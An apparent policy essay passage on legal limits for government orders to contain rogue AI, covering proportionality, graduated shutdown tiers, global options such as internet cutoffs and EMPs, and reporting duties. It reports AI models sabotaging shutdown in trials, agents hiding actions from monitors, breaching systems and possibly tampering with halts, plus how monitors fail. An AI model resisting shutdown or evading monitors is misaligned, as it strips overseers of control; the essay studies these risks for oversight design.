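| Cutting off a large country's internet | $10 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| Halting an economy the size of America's | $80 billion | 1 in 1 million |

An official who believes there is a one in a million chance of catastrophe could justify halting the whole economy, and it would be hard to refute someone who only claimed to believe this. If future generations were counted as well, an even smaller chance would be enough.

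Philosophers know a version of this problem as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every other consideration. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that if the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as their severity rises, the expected loss has no upper limit, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would justify spending almost anything to avoid it. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only under special assumptions about those probabilities and about how people value extreme losses. His reply is less reassuring for AI, because there is hardly any data to estimate the probabilities.

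Suitability still rules some measures out. If an order doesn't make extinction less likely, it has no benefit, however terrible extinction would be. The risk of extinction could not justify closing a data centre that the system has already left. If Anthropic's tests are right, it could not have justified the June directive either, because the same capability remained available elsewhere. But the British version of this step requires only a logical connection, which an official can nearly always find, since switching off any computer removes one place where a hidden copy might run. A statute should require stronger evidence than that for drastic measures.

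Necessity also rules out some measures, such as demolishing a data centre when disconnecting it would contain the system just as well, or stopping every company's models when only one has gone wrong. It rules out much less when the milder option is even slightly less effective. Suppose the daily chance of extinction is one in a million, and throttling removes 80 per cent of that risk, while a shutdown removes all of it but costs another $45 million a day. The one-in-five-million risk left after throttling amounts to an expected loss of $16 billion a day, more than 350 times the extra cost of the shutdown. A judge would struggle to call this loss of protection acceptable, so the necessity step ends up repeating the balancing step.

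Another reply is that drastic measures can cause catastrophes too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. Cutting the power would kill people who depend on it. Shutting down AI systems could take away tools needed to defend against a rogue one, and a government able to switch off a country's networks might use that ability to stay in power. Officials who count a one in a million chance of disaster from an AI system should count equally small chances of disaster from their response. A small chance of catastrophe then doesn't automatically justify the harshest measure, though this reasoning doesn't tell officials which risk is greater.

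A legislature could also tell officials to ignore any probability they can't support with evidence about the system in question. This is probably the most useful rule for everyday cases, but a new kind of danger may leave little evidence until it is too late. The law could therefore let officials take short, reversible measures on thin evidence, such as pausing one model for two days, and require far more evidence for measures that endanger lives.

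### Limits that no balancing can override

Lawmakers can also forbid certain measures in advance, whatever the danger. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it may never use torture or slavery. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act forbids emergency regulations that conscript people, ban strikes or create offences carrying more than three months in prison. The British government relied on other laws during the pandemic, so the pandemic did not test these limits.

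Germany's Constitutional Court went further in February 2006. It struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The judges held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because it may not weigh human dignity against other lives. They left open what the state might do if an attack aimed to destroy the constitutional order itself, so it is unclear whether even this absolute limit covers the most extreme case.

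For AI, a statute might forbid officials to cut power to hospitals, block emergency calls or destroy the only copy of a model's weights. The ban on cutting power to hospitals conflicts with the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, where a government accepts the failure of life-support equipment to prevent extinction. If the danger were real, few people would want officials to obey the ban. But an exception for extinction would let officials ignore the ban just by claiming that extinction was possible.

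The best compromise may be to bar any single official from ordering the most destructive measures, but let the legislature lift the ban for a particular incident by a large majority. A minister would then have to persuade opponents that the danger was real before acting. The delay could be fatal if a system spreads in minutes. Still, these measures would themselves kill people, and under the arithmetic above a minister acting alone would have almost no reason to stop.

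### How strictly courts review emergency measures

Proportionality restrains officials only if they expect somebody to enforce it. Britain's 2004 Belmarsh ruling is the usual evidence that judges will. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament had let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if they could not deport them. Most of the nine Law Lords, then the country's highest judges, deferred to the government's view that an emergency threatened the nation, but eight of them ruled against the detentions. They reasoned that British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. The foreign suspects could also leave for any country that would take them, which was hard to square with the claim that they were so dangerous.

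The judges deferred on whether a danger existed but looked closely at whether the measure matched it. That is encouraging for AI cases, where judges would also struggle to assess the danger. Like the detention law, the June directive restricted foreigners because of a risk that citizens could create too, although export controls treat foreigners differently by design. The ruling only declared the detention law incompatible with human rights, so the detentions continued until Parliament replaced the scheme in March 2005.

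*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, compared the US Supreme Court's civil rights and liberties decisions in war and peace over about six decades. During wars and other international crises, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against people claiming a right in cases unrelated to the war, but the study found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

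The study's explanation is that in war cases the justices avoid weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. This explanation is a conjecture. The small number of war cases also makes an effect harder to detect, and the data could not include cases that people never brought because they expected to lose.

In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused by five to four to lift California's pandemic limits on worship. In November it blocked New York's stricter limits, also by five to four, partly because the state could have used less restrictive rules. The justices may have grown less deferential as the emergency went on, but Amy Coney Barrett had also replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two rulings, and her vote decided the second.

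Courts are also slow. The Bank Mellat judgment came three years and eight months after the Treasury's order, and the Belmarsh ruling came three years after the detention law. New York's worship limits lasted about seven weeks before the Supreme Court intervened. That is fast for a court, but more than twice as long as the June directive lasted.

If a judge had reviewed that directive in time, proportionality might not have come up. The 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so the main argument left would have been that the department exceeded its powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims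 New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

If Epstein and her colleagues are right, judges will be more willing to ask whether an official had the power to act than whether the official struck the right balance. Congress could therefore make suitability and necessity conditions of the power. A Secretary who never considered a milder measure would then have acted without authority, and a judge could rule on that without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

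## Graduated response tiers: matching the measure to the danger

Officials can satisfy the necessity step only if they know what milder measures are available. Response tiers list those measures in advance and set rules for escalating and de-escalating.

The ladder below has seven tiers. The five mildest, up to shutting down a data centre, cover the six halting points that Perez lists. The two harshest apply to the networks that connect those points, which he does not list.

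| Tier | Who can do it | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the system | The model's provider | Rapid or large-scale activity | The same activity, more slowly | All users, through delays |
| Disable a capability | The provider, or the firm that deployed the agent | One kind of task, or one tool | Other tools that can do the same job | People with a legitimate use for it |
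| Suspend accounts | The provider, the deploying firm, or the service that issued the password | Anything that needs those accounts | Agents with other accounts | People who share the accounts |
| Stop the model | The provider | New output for every customer | Commands already sent, and copies held by others | Every customer |
| Shut down servers or a data centre | The cloud operator, data centre or utility | All computing in one place | Copies elsewhere | Unrelated firms in the same building |
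| Isolate a network | The network's operator | Traffic in and out | Anything already inside | Everyone who relies on the network |
| Disconnect a region | Internet providers, usually on a government's order | Most internet traffic | Local machines, satellite links and some private lines | The whole population |

The table ranks measures by how much they harm bystanders, and a harsher measure isn't always more effective. Disconnecting a region does little to stop a system from damaging the server it runs on, whereas suspending one account might stop it completely. If a measure fails, officials should ask which other measure can reach the system instead of assuming that the next harsher one will.

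### How the tiers work in practice

Suspending accounts can be more effective than it seems. Perez points out that a model only produces output. To send an email, an agent needs an ordinary program with access to an email account, so revoking that program's password stops the email whatever the model writes.

Instructing a model to accept a shutdown is less reliable. Perez cites over 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and in a benchmark built from ordinary situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases, making resistance one of the rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

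Companies also need to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If companies cannot securely verify government orders, a criminal could use a forged one to take a hospital's software offline.

Harm to bystanders rises sharply when officials shut down a whole building. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 damaged 96 systems, and staff switched off the rest to protect them, bringing the total offline to 647 by the government's first count. Many stayed down for weeks. Isolating a network can be as disruptive. When Ireland's health service took all its computer systems offline in May 2021 to stop ransomware from spreading, hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper.

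Disconnecting a region affects nearly everyone in it and still leaves gaps. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to cut off their customers, and most of the country lost access for five days. Some Egyptians got online anyway by dialling foreign providers over telephone lines. An AI system with a satellite link could presumably get around a shutdown too.

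### Measures with worldwide reach

Disconnecting one region wouldn't contain a system that had copied itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and found serious limits and risks in all of them.

Shutting down the global internet would be hard because its designers built it to survive failures. The government could target the system that routes traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the thirteen root servers behind the internet's address book might be easier, since nine of their twelve operators have American headquarters. But other servers store copies of the address book, so lookups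 would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could avoid lookups by using numerical addresses.

Crews could also disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would keep working. None of these methods would delete the AI system, and people would have to hunt for its copies without the internet.

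A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would mean exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which may protect many data centres. The power grid, which people would need to fight back, is more vulnerable. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike. If officials know which machines to target, Vermeer thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better.

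Governments could instead release AI programs to fight the rogue system. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. Others would search for the rogue system and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative and could escape control. A program that searches for the rogue system might need as much independence as its target. The program's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take computing power wherever it could find it.

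Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism doesn't apply to most of the response tiers. One drastic measure he considers, an electromagnetic pulse, could backfire. If it destroyed the power grid but spared the AI system, it would make extinction more likely.

### When no tier would restore control

Gruetzemacher bases his taxonomy on the two halves of the narrow definition of loss of control. Where regaining control is "extremely costly", governments need a plan for containment. Where it is "impossible", no response plan can help, and the only useful work is done beforehand to make such a situation recoverable. He suggests building cryptographic locks into the hardware of robots so they can't operate without authorisation, and giving people physical switches to shut down energy infrastructure quickly. These defences rely on mathematical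 and physical limits that even a far more intelligent system couldn't get round.

Players in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) were similarly doubtful about acting late. They took the roles of senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise shows what informed people believed about a fictional attack, but it doesn't show what would happen in a real one.

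In a real incident, officials would struggle to tell a system that is impossible to contain from one that is very difficult to contain. If three measures have failed, the system may be beyond control, or officials may have chosen the wrong measures. A statute shouldn't let them treat repeated failure as a reason for ever harsher orders.

Gruetzemacher also divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. An accident might involve many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. An adversarial system deliberately works against the people trying to control it and adapts to what they do, so he recommends planned escalation, in which someone authorises and verifies each step.

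He ranks responses to accidents and to adversarial systems in three classes of severity. For accidents, the responses run from automatic kill switches inside a company, through emergency shutdowns by a national regulator, to shutdowns across several countries. For adversarial systems, they start with closer monitoring and isolating particular targets, then move to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and end with cutting off electricity and production.

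This scheme doesn't fit one of his examples well, in which a society slowly becomes so dependent on AI that it can no longer switch it off. He counts this as an accident, but tripping a circuit breaker would cause the very harm that people feared. His division is more useful for sudden incidents, though officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. A short automatic halt is a sensible start in either case, because it stops an accident and gives investigators time to look for an adversary.

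### Rules for moving up and down

Other fields have used ladders like this for decades.

| Ladder | What triggers a tier | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market circuit breakers | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 index in one day | 15 minutes at 7 or 13 per cent, the rest of the day at 20 | The clock |
| US grid emergency alerts | All available generation in use; then measures to reduce demand; then power cuts, imminent or under way | No fixed limit, with hourly updates at the two higher levels | Supply and reserves are adequate again |
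| WHO pandemic phases, 2009 version | How far a new virus has spread among people and between countries | No fixed limit | The WHO's judgement |

The WHO's pandemic phases are an example of a poor entry condition. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how severe it was. On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared its highest phase for swine flu because the virus was spreading in several parts of the world, although most people who caught it had a mild illness. The declaration triggered contracts that required some governments to buy large amounts of vaccine. An independent review in 2011 found the phases needlessly complex and criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 the WHO separated its global phases from national action and told countries to assess their own risk.

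A tier system for AI could repeat this mistake by counting copies or infected machines. An agent that has spread to a million laptops to send advertisements is less dangerous than one that controls a single chemical plant. The condition for entering a tier should combine what the system can do, what it is doing and how far it has spread.

It also matters who is behind an attack. Players in the RAND exercise favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Governments shouldn't have to identify the attacker before taking a mild measure, but they probably should before cutting off a foreign network.

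Precise triggers suit the lower tiers. Under a 2024 Chinese technical document, providers suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in one day. The rule is aimed at people, but a provider could count an agent's attempts to get round its restrictions in the same way. The count has to cover a series of actions because, as Perez notes, an agent often drifts into harm through small steps that each look reasonable. In one study he cites, a simple monitor caught most violations three or four steps before they happened.

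Precise triggers also help because people hesitate. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. But an AI system might learn a precise threshold and stay just below it. A statute could state the general standard and let companies keep their monitors' exact settings confidential.

Officials should be allowed to skip tiers. American grid operators, for example, may declare whichever alert level the situation requires without first declaring the lower ones. An official who skips a tier when restricting an AI system should record why the milder measure would have failed or taken too long. Officials should also be allowed to skip tiers when easing restrictions, and if investigators find that they blamed the wrong system, its restrictions should end at once.

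Time limits should get shorter as measures become harsher, because an hour without a region's internet does far more harm than an hour of throttling. Stock exchanges close for longer after a bigger fall, but an hour without trading does roughly the same harm whatever caused it. A legislature might allow 30 days for throttling one model, seven for stopping it, two for closing a data centre and a few hours for disconnecting a region, and require fresh evidence for each renewal.

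The approval required can also depend on how severe the measure is. Perez notes that American workplace inspectors can't close a dangerous plant themselves, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act, however, lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court would take too long. An AI statute could let an agency order milder measures on its own but require a judge's approval for harsher ones, before the order if possible and within hours of it if not.

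The conditions for moving to a lower tier should depend on the kind of incident. After an accident, it may be enough to show that the faulty connection is gone. If the system was adversarial, it should undergo the same examination and search for copies that a renewal decision requires. In both cases, the company should first cancel the agent's scheduled tasks, or the agent may resume what it was doing. A lower tier can then take effect when the order expires.

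### Whether climbing takes too long

The main objection to a graduated response is that a fast system could spread while officials try milder measures first. Suppose a system starts as one copy, the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, and the first five measures have no effect. If officials give each measure half an hour, there will be more than 32,000 copies by the time they try the sixth, compared with eight if they act effectively after the first half hour.

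Graduated tiers can still allow a fast response. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator went through all three alert levels in little more than an hour and ordered power cuts. The grid came within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks. The operator could act quickly because the thresholds and the authority already existed.

Automatic measures can be faster still. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, some to a cent, because the pause covered only the futures contract. The market-wide circuit breakers never tripped because they then required a 10 per cent fall, and the main index had dropped a little over 9 per cent. Regulators later lowered the threshold to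 7 per cent and added limits for individual shares.

This supports starting with brief, reversible, automatic measures that someone reviews within hours. If stopping a model costs $50 million a day, as in the earlier examples, a six-hour halt costs $12.5 million. Ten such halts cost $125 million, so they would be worthwhile even if nine were false alarms, provided the tenth prevented a larger loss. A single unnecessary seven-day order would cost $350 million. The five days that H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary to answer a company's objection would be far too long for this kind of review.

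Brief halts have their own dangers. Perez compares AI agents to chemical plants, where suddenly cutting the power can cause the explosion operators wanted to avoid. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave both the old and new sets incomplete. Developers would need to design safe stopping points for such tasks, and the law would need to exempt some systems from automatic halts. The law should also cap the total hours of halts in a month, so that an agency can't string short ones together into a long shutdown without proper approval.

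A badly designed trigger can make an emergency worse. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, and on 7 January it shut within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme that day, its fourth in operation. An AI company that expects a small incident to trigger a harsh order may similarly rush to hide the incident. This is a reason to keep the first tier mild and leave a wide gap between its trigger and the next tier's.

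The Texas power cuts show another way for a measure to backfire. Utilities cut off gas facilities that supplied power stations, because few of the facilities had registered as critical, and this deepened the shortage. Officials closing a data centre could also switch off the security tools that defenders were using against the rogue system. Governments could reduce this risk by listing such services before an emergency.

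### What developers already automate

Some companies are building the lower tiers. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though that is the company's own judgement in hindsight. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

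OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good model for the first tier of a public response system, because the activity stops if nobody can decide. A short expiry would then end the halt unless someone justified continuing it.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator choose whether to halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the passwords the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024, CNAS proposed that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

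Automatic halts depend on detecting the problem, and the evidence on detection is less encouraging. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

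The halting mechanism can also become a target. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely, and they found it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. A capable AI system might likewise try to tamper with an automatic halt, so someone needs to be able to operate each tier by hand.

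These company measures are also voluntary. Perez finds that none of the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Although no law required it to, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments. This was a middle-tier response, and OpenAI continued to develop the model.

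## Mandatory reporting while an order is in force

Expiry dates, proportionality and response tiers do little to restrain officials if nobody outside the agency knows an order exists. A reporting duty requires officials to disclose an order while it is in force, when a court or legislature can still change it.

Several AI laws already require companies to report incidents. California's S.B. 53, for example, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports may give officials grounds for an order, but only a government's report on its own order limits what officials can do. H.R. 9917 requires such a report but sets no deadline, while NC12 requires one within seven days.

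### The parts of a reporting duty

A statute has to specify who reports, to whom, how soon and in what detail, as well as what officials may withhold and what happens if they report nothing. The table compares three laws on these points.

| Part of the duty | US War Powers Resolution | India's telecom suspension rules, after a 2020 ruling | Britain's section 94 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The president | The official who suspends the service | The minister |
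| To whom | The leaders of both Houses of Congress | A committee of officials, and the public | Both Houses of Parliament |
| How soon | 48 hours | Next working day for the committee, no fixed time for the public | No deadline |
| Content | Reasons, legal authority, likely scope and duration | The order and its reasons | A copy of the direction |
| What officials may withhold | The Resolution doesn't specify | Parts they can justify withholding to a court | Anything the minister thinks would harm national security, foreign relations or commercial interests |
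| If no report comes | A 60-day limit still runs, from the date the report was due | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

A fourth case, the American protocol for cutting mobile phone service, had no comparable duty, so outsiders had to sue for information.

### War powers reports that avoid the time limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must then report to Congress at least every six months. The president must withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 if they need longer to leave safely, unless Congress has authorised the operation.

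The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution applies only to hostilities, a word the Resolution doesn't define. Presidents sent Congress well over a hundred reports in the first forty years, but only one cited the clause that starts the 60-day period. President Ford sent that report in 1975, after American forces had recaptured the merchant ship *Mayaguez* and the fighting was over. Other presidents usually described their reports as "consistent with" the Resolution, which let them inform Congress without conceding that any deadline applied.

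By law, the clock is also supposed to start if the president should have reported hostilities and didn't. But someone has to establish that a report was due, and American courts have been unwilling to. In 1982 a federal judge dismissed a suit by members of Congress who argued that President Reagan should have reported on military advisers in El Salvador. The judge thought Congress was better placed to decide whether the advisers faced hostilities. Representative Tom Campbell forced votes on the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and then sued to enforce the Resolution, also without success, as the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* records. The bombing lasted 78 days. In 2011 President Obama reported on the air campaign in Libya within two days, then continued it past the sixtieth day, arguing that it didn't amount to hostilities.

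The reports have informed Congress, often quickly, but have rarely limited the president. Part of the problem is that whether the limit applies depends on a word whose meaning can be disputed. An AI statute could avoid this by requiring a report whenever an official tells a company to slow, restrict or stop a system, whatever the official calls the instruction. Otherwise officials could phone a company that depends on government contracts, ask it to switch off a model, and later say they had given no order. Any time limit should run from the instruction, since the company will have a record of when it arrived.

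### A publication duty that officials ignored

Indian officials may suspend phone and internet services under rules first issued in 2017. Normally the most senior home affairs official in the national or state government gives the order. In an urgent case a less senior official may do so, but the order lapses unless a superior confirms it within 24 hours. A copy of the order, with reasons, must reach a review committee by the next working day. The committee's three senior officials have five working days to decide whether the order was lawful. The 2017 rules did not require anyone to publish the order.

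In August 2019 India's government cut off communications in Kashmir while ending the region's autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the shutdown, but the government did not produce all the orders in court, saying that officials changed them too often. *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (Ramana, 2020) held that people must be able to see an order that affects their lives, and that the authorities must publish every suspension order so that people can contest it. It also required them to review orders every seven days, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The court left the shutdown in place and told officials to reconsider it.

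Compliance was poor almost from the start. By May 2020 the authorities had restored mobile internet in Kashmir only at a very slow speed, and petitioners told the Supreme Court of India that no review committee existed there. The court did not rule on the restriction or give the petitioners a remedy. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court's refusal to lift internet restrictions* called this a failure to apply the court's earlier judgment. The court instead asked a special committee of senior officials from the governments responsible for the restriction to look into the complaint. Full-speed service returned in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began, and in 2024 the court had to tell the government to publish the committee's decisions.

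In December 2021 parliament's communications committee reported that neither the home ministry nor the telecom department kept a record of internet shutdowns in India, according to Scroll.in's *No centralised, verifiable record on internet shutdowns, says parliamentary panel*. The committee also said officials had "grossly misused" the rules, ThePrint reported. Fourteen months later it criticised the telecom department for still keeping no record and for ignoring several of its recommendations, according to Business Standard's *Parl panel pulls up DoT on internet shutdowns*. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, found that 18 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the Bhasin ruling, and that 11 of them had not published their orders.

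Indian state governments give most of these orders, often to deal with local unrest, and there are so many that they are hard to track. Orders against AI companies would presumably be rarer and come from one national agency, so a missing report would be easier to notice. But Indian officials also had little reason to publish their orders, because an unpublished order remained in force. Secrecy also weakened the 24-hour rule, because people outside the government could not check whether a superior had confirmed an order in time if they had never seen it. New rules in November 2024 added the duty to publish to the regulations.

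### A secrecy exception that replaced the rule

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give phone and internet companies directions that seemed necessary for national security. The minister had to put a copy of each direction before Parliament, unless the minister thought disclosure would do harm. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal the direction.

From 2001, ministers used section 94 to make companies hand over communications records in bulk to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The public did not learn of this until the home secretary announced it in November 2015. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled in 2016 that the collection had breached the right to privacy until that announcement, because the power was hidden and inadequately supervised. In 2018 it also found that many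 of the directions had been unlawful because the foreign secretary had left GCHQ to choose which records to demand. Parliament might have caught that mistake years earlier if it had seen the directions.

The Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), the watchdog for these powers, had to ask for very basic improvements. Its *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 describes how the agencies had made records available for inspection, set up a way to send IOCCO copies of the directions and begun six-monthly reviews. By then, ministers had held the power for 32 years. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* repealed section 94, which had granted the power, and a senior judge must now approve the notices that replaced the directions.

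Section 94 is a better guide to milder containment measures than to shutdowns, because customers can't see bulk collection but would notice if a popular AI service shut down. If an agency told a company to throttle a model or disable one capability, users might blame a technical fault, and the restriction could last for years. A reporting duty that covered only full shutdowns would miss these cases.

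The public can also learn of an order from the company that receives it, if the company is allowed to disclose it. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became public because Anthropic announced it. An AI statute could let officials keep an order's technical details confidential but never its existence, so that the company could reveal the order if the government failed to report it.

### SOP 303 and the secret playbook

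Standard Operating Procedure 303 sets out how to cut off mobile phone networks in an emergency. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. described the process in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015). State homeland security advisers or federal officials decide to suspend service. A national coordination centre then asks them a set list of questions to check that a shutdown is necessary, confirms that the request is genuine and notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores service. The procedure is formally voluntary for the companies.

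The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the document in July 2012. A year earlier, transit officials in San Francisco had cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. The transit agency made that decision itself, but the shutdown drew attention to the federal protocol. Rotenberg, McCall and colleagues (2013) argued in their court brief, *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, that people could not have an informed debate about shutdown powers without seeing the rules.

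Homeland Security first replied that it could find no such document, then found one and released it with almost everything blacked out, including the list of questions. In November 2013 a district judge ordered the department to release the text, but the appeals court reversed the order. It accepted that criminals who knew the verification methods could pose as officials, block a shutdown and use the network to set off bombs, and that the department didn't have to identify the people at risk. After the case went back to the district court, the department released a somewhat fuller version in July 2015, three years after the request. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal.

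The fear of impersonation is reasonable, and it would apply to AI containment too. But it justifies keeping the passwords and call-back procedures secret much better than it justifies hiding the questions officials must answer before they cut off a city's phones. The judges presumed that the coordination centre knew it should restore service promptly. They also wrote that the London bombers of 2005 set off their explosives by mobile phone, although British investigators found that they had done it by hand. Readers can correct that error because the judgment is public, but they could not correct a similar one in a secret protocol.

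Under a 2013 California law, agencies need a judge's order before they interrupt phone service. In an extreme emergency they can act first, but must apply for an order soon afterwards. This means at least one person outside the agency hears its reasons in time to act on them.

### What an attacker or an AI system could learn

A public report could help the next attacker. If it reveals that investigators found a rogue agent through a pattern in its network traffic, other attackers can avoid that pattern. A hidden copy of the AI system with internet access could also read the report and learn how investigators were searching for it, and developers might later train new models on the published text. But if the government keeps everything secret, the company's customers can't challenge the order, independent experts can't check the evidence, and a minister can describe a commercial favour as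 an emergency.

The conflict is smaller if the law treats the playbook, the order and the technical evidence separately. Knowing that officials must consider throttling before a shutdown doesn't help anyone evade either measure. A company knows it has received an order, and a throttled system may detect that it is running slowly. Most of the facts worth hiding are in the technical evidence, such as how the monitors work and where investigators will look next, and in the methods for verifying an order.

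Suppose an agency suspends a coding agent for seven days after it hides actions from a monitor. The public notice could name the company and product, cite the legal power, and state that the agent concealed its activity. It could also give the end date, report that about 40,000 firms have lost access, and explain that officials considered throttling but found that the agent could still act. This would not reveal how the monitor caught the agent, but it would give a firm that relied on the product enough information to ask a court why disabling one tool would not have worked.

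Sometimes even the existence of an order is sensitive. If investigators are about to seize servers that hold hidden copies, a public notice could prompt the copies to move. Delaying the notice by a day or two seems justified in such cases, provided a judge or a legislative committee is told immediately. A longer delay is harder to defend, because the shutdown itself will usually alert anything watching.

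The AI system may still be able to read a playbook that is kept from the public. Homeland Security said it could not easily classify SOP 303 because it had to share the document with state officials and phone companies. An AI playbook would go to developers, cloud operators and chip makers, some of which let AI agents search their internal files. So the secret parts should be short, and companies should keep them on systems that their agents can't access.

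### Four ways to limit secrecy

| Remedy | Who could contest the order in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice with a classified annex | The company, its customers and legislators | Officials may put too much in the annex |
| Report to a legislative committee with security clearance | A few legislators | Members can't tell the public, and may lack expertise |
| Delayed publication | Only those told earlier | The order may have ended by then |
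| Automatic lapse if officials file no report | Nobody, unless the report is also informative | A missed deadline could release a dangerous system |

A public notice with an annex does the most to help people affected by an order, but section 94 shows that an exception can become the usual practice. The statute could list the facts that must always appear in the notice and let officials withhold others only if they give their reasons in the annex. A judge with clearance could move withheld material into the notice if those reasons were weak.

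American intelligence law relies heavily on reports to congressional committees. In January 1986 President Reagan secretly approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress, although the law required "timely" notice. Legislators learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Congress tightened the law in 1991. Even when officials report, committee members may be unable to use what they hear. After a briefing on secret surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff. A committee that oversees AI containment would need technical staff with the same clearance as its members.

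Technical details are suited to delayed publication because they stop being useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed the fault. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI statute could set a similar delay for publishing the annex and require a judge's permission to extend it. Bystanders who lost money might then get evidence in time to claim compensation, but too late to shorten the order.

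### Making an order lapse without a report

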